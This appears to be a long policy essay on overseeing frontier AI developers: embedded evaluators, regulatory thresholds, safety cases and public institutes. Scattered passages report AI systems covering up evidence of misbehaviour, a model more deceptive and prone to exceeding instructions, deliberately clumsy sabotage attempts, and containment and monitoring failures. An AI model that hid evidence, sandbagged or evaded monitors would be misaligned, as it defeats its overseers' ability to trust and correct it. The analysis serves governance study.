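Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction undermines a main purpose of embedding evaluators, because the public will learn nothing from Transluce about these models, which have not had a final pre-release test. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers, will get the complete report, and any action will depend on that committee.

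METR's first detailed report under deep access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a broader right than it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic explained that the removed details could have helped other developers advance faster.

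Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and publishing a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous. But as AI gets better at research, evidence about risk will more often also be a trade secret, and readers would have to accept more conclusions on trust. METR has at least shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access.

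### Employees as a source

Documents rarely contain everything an evaluator needs to know. In conversation, an engineer may mention that a monitor was off for a week, or that a team ignored an alarm because it had gone off falsely so many times. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

OpenAI's rules are stricter. Apollo can freely discuss substance only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.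 OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Some control is justified, since a casual remark may be wrong and an approved list reduces the risk of leaks. But employees are most useful for revealing problems that nobody has written down, and a worried employee may not want the company to know they talked. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI and alleges 80 incidents of loss of control. Whatever the right number, an assessor who has to name a topic before asking about it would probably miss many such incidents.

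This question became more urgent when OpenAI dismissed several of its safety researchers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, who helps whistleblowers in the industry, treats the dismissals as a warning against self-policing. Neither point depends on whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Even if it did, colleagues who don't know those grounds may decide that talking about safety problems is too risky, and an assessor would never find out who had stayed silent.

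### Levels of assurance and audit laws

Access is what an evaluator can see, while assurance is how confident someone else can be in the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make audits comparable. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to detect problems even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

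By that standard, Transluce's six-week pilot ranks near the bottom. METR has broader access to Anthropic, but it works on Anthropic's laptops with Anthropic's tools, so a company that wanted to hide something could control what appears on them. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this. The highest level matters because, once AI systems write much of a company's code and keep many of its records, an auditor has to allow for deception by the systems as well as by the company.

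Companies give evaluators access voluntarily under all of these agreements, and the White House accord in which they pledged to use outside evaluators is also voluntary. Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed partial remedies. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI developers, who would then gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would give companies a reason to accept scrutiny, but they might choose the least strict certifier, so the state would have to watch the certifiers closely.

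The other bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. Registration could help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it would not help an honest auditor when a company refuses access, which is the more serious problem for the most capable systems.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. In both cases, outsiders work on site, read confidential documents and get to know the institution over time. They can notice gradual changes that annual visitors would miss.

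But a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and regulators can order it to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them. Being able to publish is still an advantage, because bank examiners generally keep their findings about individual banks secret.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow methods refined over decades, while METR has six people who also have to design their own tests. Rotation makes examiners less likely to adopt the views of a bank's staff. Rotating AI evaluators would be hard because few people have the necessary skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the supply of outside assessors as still relatively nascent.

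Bank examiners also have a poor record of getting banks to fix the problems they find. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors had legal powers, established methods and a subject they understood, which is more than any AI evaluator has today.

### Whether access keeps its value

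Krell wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow with the capability of the models. Some simple arithmetic shows why that would be difficult. Six people who each read 50 records a day for 20 working days get through 6,000 records. If one record in 10,000 shows a serious problem and they choose at random, their chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

If the agents then do ten times as much work with the same number of serious problems, the chance falls to about 6%, and restoring it would take 60 evaluators. In practice, evaluators look first at records that a monitor has flagged. This is far more efficient, but it makes them depend on the monitor, and METR has found flaws in both companies' monitoring systems.

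Outside evaluators can also use AI to read the records. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on AI agents because there was too much material to read themselves. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Better models will make fewer of these mistakes. But an evaluator who uses a company's own model to examine that company's agents risks missing errors that the model and the agents share, a problem that also weakens any panel of similar AI judges. A model disposed to protect its copies could also leave things out of its analysis.

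A larger team would not necessarily understand what it found. In METR's assessment of automated research, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were as uncertain as METR about how to combine them. Those researchers already had every document and tool the company could offer, so more access would not have solved the problem. Evaluation was already limited by how well people understood the evidence, at a time when Genewein and colleagues did not yet consider any system an AGI.

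The records may also become less reliable. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. It argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as strictly as their most critical security systems. One solution is to immediately copy each record to a computer that the agents cannot reach. Evaluators can check that this computer exists and is isolated even if they don't understand the agents' work.

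Evaluators could also lose their independence for more ordinary reasons. A company can hire an evaluator's staff, or choose a different evaluator next time if it dislikes the conclusions. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Such rules address financial interests better than they address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. Deep access also makes evaluators targets for theft. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

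Access will probably stay useful longest for finding out what people at the company did. An evaluator can use emails and approval records to check whether managers ran a promised test before connecting a new model to the company's servers, whether someone switched off a monitor, and who approved the decision. These records do not become harder to read as models improve, and they lose their value only when AI systems start making those decisions themselves.

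## Thresholds that bring rules into force

Nobody has to act on an evaluator's finding unless a law or company policy requires it. Most rules for advanced AI take effect at a threshold, a measured value above which a developer must test more, report more or hold a model back. Thresholds exempt developers whose systems pose little danger from these requirements. They also let lawmakers and companies settle the requirements before a valuable product is waiting for release.

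Governments, companies and researchers have used or proposed four kinds of measure:

| Measure | Example | Who measures it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act | The developer, from its own records | Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute |
| Capability | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity | The developer, with its own tests | Models pass the highest level |
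| Company size | $1 billion a year of spending on AI research | Accountants | Falling costs let small developers build what once took a large one |
| Rate of progress | A sustained doubling of the pace | The developer, from surveys and internal records | The normal pace used for comparison rises |

### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

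For models of the same type, training compute correlates strongly with ability. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Regulators could also prepare for a model before anyone has tested it. Large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the amount of compute roughly predicts what a new model will be able to do.

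The prediction goes out of date as algorithms improve. If a given level of ability takes C₀ operations today and algorithms become g times as efficient every year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Genewein and colleagues use g = 3, which means that the same ability needs 27 times less compute after three years. They also cite an estimate of 6, which makes it 216 times less. A model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would then need 3.7 × 10²³ or 4.6 × 10²², and would no longer fall under the AI Act's presumption of risk.

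Legislators could keep updating the compute threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose. To keep covering every model above a fixed level of ability, they would have to divide the threshold by 3 to 6 each year. To cover only the most advanced models, they would have to raise it, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. After three years, a threshold that followed the largest runs would be 64 times as high. Even at the low end of the 3 to 6 range, a model with the ability that the law originally targeted would need 27 times less compute than before, which would put it below the new threshold by a factor of about 1,700 (64 × 27). Leaving such models uncovered may be acceptable for some dangers, because software companies can repair the flaws that an older model can find, but a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous.

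The AI Act makes more provision for raising the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the European Commission amend the threshold in response to more efficient algorithms and hardware. SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, after which California's legislature would have to make any change. At the efficiency gains above, a threshold that officials correct every year is wrong by a factor of 3 to 6 at most. If the correction takes two years, the error grows to a factor of 9 to 36. A body that can change the threshold within a year, and does so, can therefore keep the error manageable.

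### Computation after training

Correcting a threshold for efficiency does not help when developers move computation out of training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks the longer it reasons. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, consider it almost certain that o1-mini used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also cite an OpenAI researcher who likened the gain from this kind of reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency ordinarily improves by a factor of 3 a year, a gain of that size would take more than ten years. The comparison comes from a conference talk and cannot hold for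 every task, but a rule that counts only training computation would miss even a far smaller gain.

A threshold applied to each model separately can also miss the danger from groups of agents. A company could run hundreds of small models together, each far below the threshold, and the group might be more dangerous than one large model above it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute that training compute is easy to define. When a developer uses one model to write practice material for another, lawmakers have to decide whether that computation counts. They also need rules for a failed run that the developer restarts halfway and for a model that keeps learning in use. They would need another rule for cases where a model above the threshold discovers a better architecture and the developer uses it to train an equally able model below the threshold. Each American state could write a different one.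 Companies could use any unclear definition to stay just under the threshold.

These definitions also affect company policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the models that SB 53 and the AI Act define. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal use only when a model might get around human oversight. A model that OpenAI kept for its own research could therefore exceed both legal thresholds and still be largely outside the framework.

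### Capability levels

Companies have mostly tied their own safety policies to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, and sets two capability levels in each area. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. If a capability could open new routes to severe harm, it is "Critical", and OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

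OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

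A capability threshold can have real effects before the tests are conclusive. While the rating was in doubt, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on Astra and kept a significant number of workloads paused until they met that standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Acting when a dangerous ability cannot be ruled out also avoids treating a failed test as proof that the ability is absent.

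But OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in only seven months, and the framework has no higher level. Astra and a successor ten times better at breaking into networks would get the same rating. OpenAI could argue that it needs no further level, because safeguards at Critical must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which demands more as models improve. That standard is reasonable, but it lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient, and a threshold was supposed to remove that discretion. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that in August OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

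Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons also depend on the company's judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the level for novel weapons. Both statements may be true, but outsiders can't easily check whether a model that gives attackers significant help could also help them make novel weapons.

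Writing such levels into law could make matters worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a duty began only once a developer had found a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one. Much of what the public knows about dangerous abilities comes from developers' own research, so a badly designed trigger could leave the public knowing less.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

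A capability level also needs a consequence that the company will accept even when doing so loses it money. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early policies that all set conditions for halting development if the developer's safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to halt under those conditions. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

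The argument for the change is that one company's pause does little good if its rivals continue, and may let a less careful rival take the lead. Openly withdrawing a promise also has some merit when a company no longer expects to keep it. But the exception applies in a close race, when every developer is under the most pressure to cut corners. If three companies are level and each will pause only once it has a significant lead, none of them will pause.

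*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats such changes as a pattern. It claims that all three leading developers walked back or worked around their safety commitments within two years and that no external standard prevented this. ARI is campaigning for a federal law, but the second claim is hard to dispute, because a company that sets its own threshold can also change it.

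### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that falls between compute and capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th token that actually appeared, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

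L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to 40%.

Such a limit would not decay the way a compute threshold does. If a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger model with the same number of chips, the model's predictions improve and its log-perplexity falls. The measure also needs no human score, and an evaluator can replace the test text whenever it may have leaked into training data.

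A threshold based on perplexity would have missed much of the progress since GPT-4. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the gain in capability came from teaching models to reason and from other training after the prediction stage. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have put both models in roughly the same position, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

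Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Microsoft's AI chief objected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. An independent body could partly solve this by giving every model the same secret text and calculating the score per character, but it still could not tell which score is dangerous. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, which nobody had predicted from its score. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

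Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they can monitor their models better, for example with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's chain of thought. He named no score. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, notes that the proposal also does not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each successive threshold. The score would then determine only when a developer has to do so, and a rough measure may be good enough for that.

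### Company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on a developer's spending rather than on measurements of its models. Their example statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Accountants can establish this without knowing how a model works, and they could still do so if the model were superhuman.

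The rules would then apply to everything the company does. A developer can create serious risks by guarding a valuable algorithm badly, failing to vet its staff, or using an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. A rule about individual models may cover none of these. Rules for companies also avoid arguments over whether a slightly modified model counts as new. Instead, the developer could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it finds in any of its systems.

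Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with the regulation of banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the bank. A drug, by contrast, stays much the same after it ships, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. AI systems that a company updates every few weeks are more like bank products.

A developer could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be conspicuous with so few developers at the frontier. They are more concerned by the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers too small for the rules to cover. They admit they have no very good answer to this, apart from investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

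Falling costs make that objection stronger every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A criminal group or a loose network of volunteers could then afford work that only a covered company can do now. Meanwhile, a company that spends $160 million this year and increases its spending by a factor of 2.5 annually would reach the $1 billion threshold in two years, even if it stayed well behind the leaders. A spending threshold is therefore a good way to identify companies that advance the frontier, but it gives no protection against abilities that have already become cheap.

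Revenue is a worse measure than spending for this purpose, because a well-funded laboratory may have nothing to sell. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that have passed 10²⁶ operations of compute and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. This spares small companies, but it also exempts any developer that falls below either threshold.

### The rate of progress

The other measures describe a model or a company at one moment. If AI systems took over AI research, the pace of change might be a better warning, since it determines how long everyone else has to respond. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this.

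Some metrics show how much of the research AI does. For example, a company could report computing costs as a share of its research budget. If it spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on staff, the share is 60%. If computing rises to $16 billion and staff costs stay the same, the share rises to 80%. This may mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that the company is training larger models. Other metrics record how researchers spend their time, how many the company employs, and which actions its AI systems may take without approval.

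Chan and colleagues are more interested in the oversight gap, their term for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could widen the gap by producing more code than people can review, or by making mistakes that are harder to notice. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed records and people can use AI to read them. To find out which is happening, a company could count the defects in AI-written code, with separate counts for thoroughly and lightly reviewed code. It could also count attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the metrics together, because more AI involvement in major decisions would be most worrying if defects were also rising.

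Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures of this kind. OpenAI's include how quickly it runs experiments and how often people have to step in to help an agent. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has said what values would trigger limits. Chan and colleagues do not offer a cut-off either.

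Part of the reason is that the share of automated work is a poor guide to speed. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the research in no time at all and people do the rest as before. Research then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

At 26%, the factor is about 1.35. It reaches 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so the nine points between 90% and 99% matter far more than the first 50. A company that could not tell 95% from 99% would not know whether to expect a twentyfold or a hundredfold speedup in its research. Real gains would be smaller, because Claude does not finish its share instantly and experiments need time and chips. The metric also stops changing once the share reaches 100%, though the research could keep accelerating.

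Anthropic's policy includes a test that is met if AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This measures acceleration directly instead of measuring one of its causes. Requiring the doubling to be sustained reduces false alarms, which are common when analysts look for acceleration in benchmark scores, but confirming it takes time. If Anthropic watched a doubled pace for six months before accepting that it was real, a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace would have taken place by then.

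The result also depends on the baseline. If progress becomes 1.5 times as fast every year, it is about five times as fast after four years, but a test that compared each year only with the one before would never detect a doubling. The baseline has to stay fixed, for example at the average pace before AI did much of the research.

All these figures come from inside the companies. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its work Claude led, so an error in Claude's judgement could affect both the work and its rating. Employees may misjudge how much time AI saves them, and companies decide which results to publish. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and that outside groups estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources. The most revealing metrics, such as defects and sabotage, still require access to company records.

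One of the 14 metrics may stay useful longer than the rest. In an oversight red-teaming experiment, a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in an isolated copy of the system's normal working environment, and counts how many attempts the company's safeguards catch. If they caught 95% of one model's attempts but only 75% of the next model's, that would be a good reason to withdraw some of the new model's permissions, however it scored on other tests. The threshold can stay at 95% even as models and safeguards improve, because the test measures one against the other, but only while the test is realistic. The result can mislead if a model makes clumsy attempts on purpose, or if it would hide a real attempt more carefully than one it had been told to make.

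### Safety cases

Under a threshold, a developer can usually go ahead if a test is inconclusive. A safety case reverses this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

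A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI set out practices for frontier training that would supply much of that evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures.

Alignment training should make the model unlikely to attempt anything harmful. OpenAI recommends cleaning training data so that a model never earns a reward for cheating. It also recommends tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, and stopping training if that recognition reaches a set level. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since the model might then learn to hide its intentions.

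Containment should stop the model if it tries to reach the outside world. Developers would repeatedly attack their own isolated environments with models from the same training runs to find gaps. Monitoring should catch whatever gets through. An alert would page a staff member and automatically pause the run. Records would go into storage that nobody, including the agents, could alter.

The strength of the argument depends on how far these layers fail independently. If each fails once in 100 dangerous situations, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million. But a flaw that lets a model out of its isolated environment may also take it out of the monitor's view. If the monitor misses half of the escapes instead of one in 100, the combined figure rises to

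0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1 in 20,000

which is 50 times as high. A safety case that multiplied the three original figures would look rigorous and be badly wrong.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks that fully implementing it would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that safety cases were in use and that a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

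Such requirements can stop the release of a model that has crossed no new capability threshold. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. The decision was probably easier because such a model would also have annoyed customers. Nobody has yet seen whether a review would hold back a model that customers would love.

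### Who can assess a safety case

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These people have the best access to the evidence, but they belong to the organisation that wants to go ahead. Embedded evaluators are more independent, but there are few of them, they have little time, and OpenAI decides what they can see. A regulator could refuse permission, but it would need staff able to find the weak point in an argument that the company's best researchers wrote, perhaps with help from the model itself.

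Some parts of a safety case are much easier to assess than others. An engineer can confirm that a computing cluster has no internet connection or that a storage system does not allow deletions, and this gets no harder as models improve. But even a model's developers may disagree about whether it has good intentions. During training, the case can rest mainly on containment. Once customers use the model, it must reach the outside world to be useful, and OpenAI acknowledges relying more at that stage on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, where the case depends most on claims that outsiders cannot yet check.

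A government could respond by accepting only the arguments its assessors can follow. It might use research spending to decide which companies must submit a safety case, and allow each model only as much access as the company can justify with such arguments. A developer that could prove its model was contained, but not that it was aligned, could keep testing it in isolation but would have to wait to release it. This would be expensive for developers and would sometimes hold back a safe model. It would also create pressure to accept weaker evidence, especially if a rival abroad had already released a similar model.

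## Public bodies and how fast they can act

To assess safety cases, a government would need experts who could read them, the legal power to reject one, and a procedure fast enough for the rejection to matter. The public bodies that work on frontier AI each have some of these.

| Body | Legal powers over developers | Staff or budget | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Test results and reports, at irregular intervals |
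| US centre (CAISSI) | None | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Guidance, but few model assessments since June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, restrict models and seek fines | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Guidelines, at irregular intervals |
| International network of institutes | None | Uses its members' staff | Occasional joint tests |
| UN scientific panel | None | 40 experts | One report a year |
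| International AI Safety Report | None | Over 100 contributing experts | About once a year, with shorter updates |

### The national institutes

The UK AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and it cannot block a release, whatever it finds. Its strength is expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has almost six times the funding of the American centre and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. In its October 2026 Budget, the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Budget also included £40 million for a new unit to investigate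 and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

The institute's advice can reach the top of government quickly. In a letter that became public on 30 November, it warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee that day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. But the international agreement he wants would come at a G20 summit in November 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he admitted the world cannot wait that long.

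British MPs want to give the country's AI safeguards more legal force. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in those safeguards, including the lack of any statutory right to examine models or power to stop an unsafe one. As Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains, the MPs would leave the institute as a technical adviser and set up a separate regulator that could pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable. There is good reason to separate testing from enforcement, because developers may show more to testers who cannot punish them. But the regulator would need people who understand the institute's findings, and it would have to recruit them from the same small pool.

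The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The order did not change what existing federal law covers.

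The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the mandate of CAISSI, a small office within it, on the web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The same office must also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

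The centre is also unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had led OpenAI's experiments on weak supervisors. His successor resigned within months, and the centre had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had by then asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring more money. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer uses $15 million because it includes part of a loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

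According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. But NIST lists an assessment of a Chinese model published in the middle of that month, so the restriction may apply mainly to American models, which the public has most reason to ask about.

A House committee voted in June to write the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would raise its budget to $20 million, well short of the $84 million that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not oblige a company or a cabinet secretary to act on its findings.

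### The EU AI Office and the international bodies

The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

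These are the strongest powers in the table, but before the Commission can fine a developer, it has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The developer can then go to court. These steps protect companies from mistakes but take months. The powers cover models that a developer places on the EU market, so they may not reach a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

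The international bodies supply information but have no authority. Ten founding members, including the UK, the US and the EU, launched the network of institutes in November 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests to check whether their methods give the same results. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025 and told it to inform policy without prescribing it.

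The International AI Safety Report reviews the research on what AI can do and how it could cause harm. The 2026 edition (Clare, Prunkl et al.) had an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The list of members includes China but not the United States. A shared account of the evidence could save negotiators from arguing about the facts first. But if the length of task that AI systems can complete, known as their time horizon, doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reports. Shorter updates between editions partly address this problem.

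### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology law, notably Gary Marchant, use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law. A 1986 American statute, for example, let investigators read emails more than 180 days old without a search warrant. Storage was expensive then, and people who left messages on a server for that long seemed to have abandoned them. Within two decades, many people kept all their email on a server for years, and the statute let investigators read most of it without a warrant.

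The philosopher David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. A legislature therefore has to choose between passing a law based on guesses and passing one late, and rapid progress leaves less time between the two.

Illinois shows how long even a prompt law can take. The state's governor signed a law in July 2026 that requires outside audits of frontier AI developers, and the first audits will take place in 2028, at least 18 months later. If time horizons double every four months, that delay contains 4.5 doublings:

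2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

A horizon of 16 hours when the governor signed would become about 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work, by the first audit. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow only about sixfold. Some of the delay is useful, because auditors need time to hire staff and agree on methods before they can do a good audit.

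A 23-fold increase in the time horizon is not a 23-fold increase in risk. Suppose that breaking into a certain hospital network would take a skilled person 40 hours, and that the chance of success follows METR's curve with b = 1. A model with a 4-hour horizon then succeeds in

1 / (1 + 40/4) ≈ 9%

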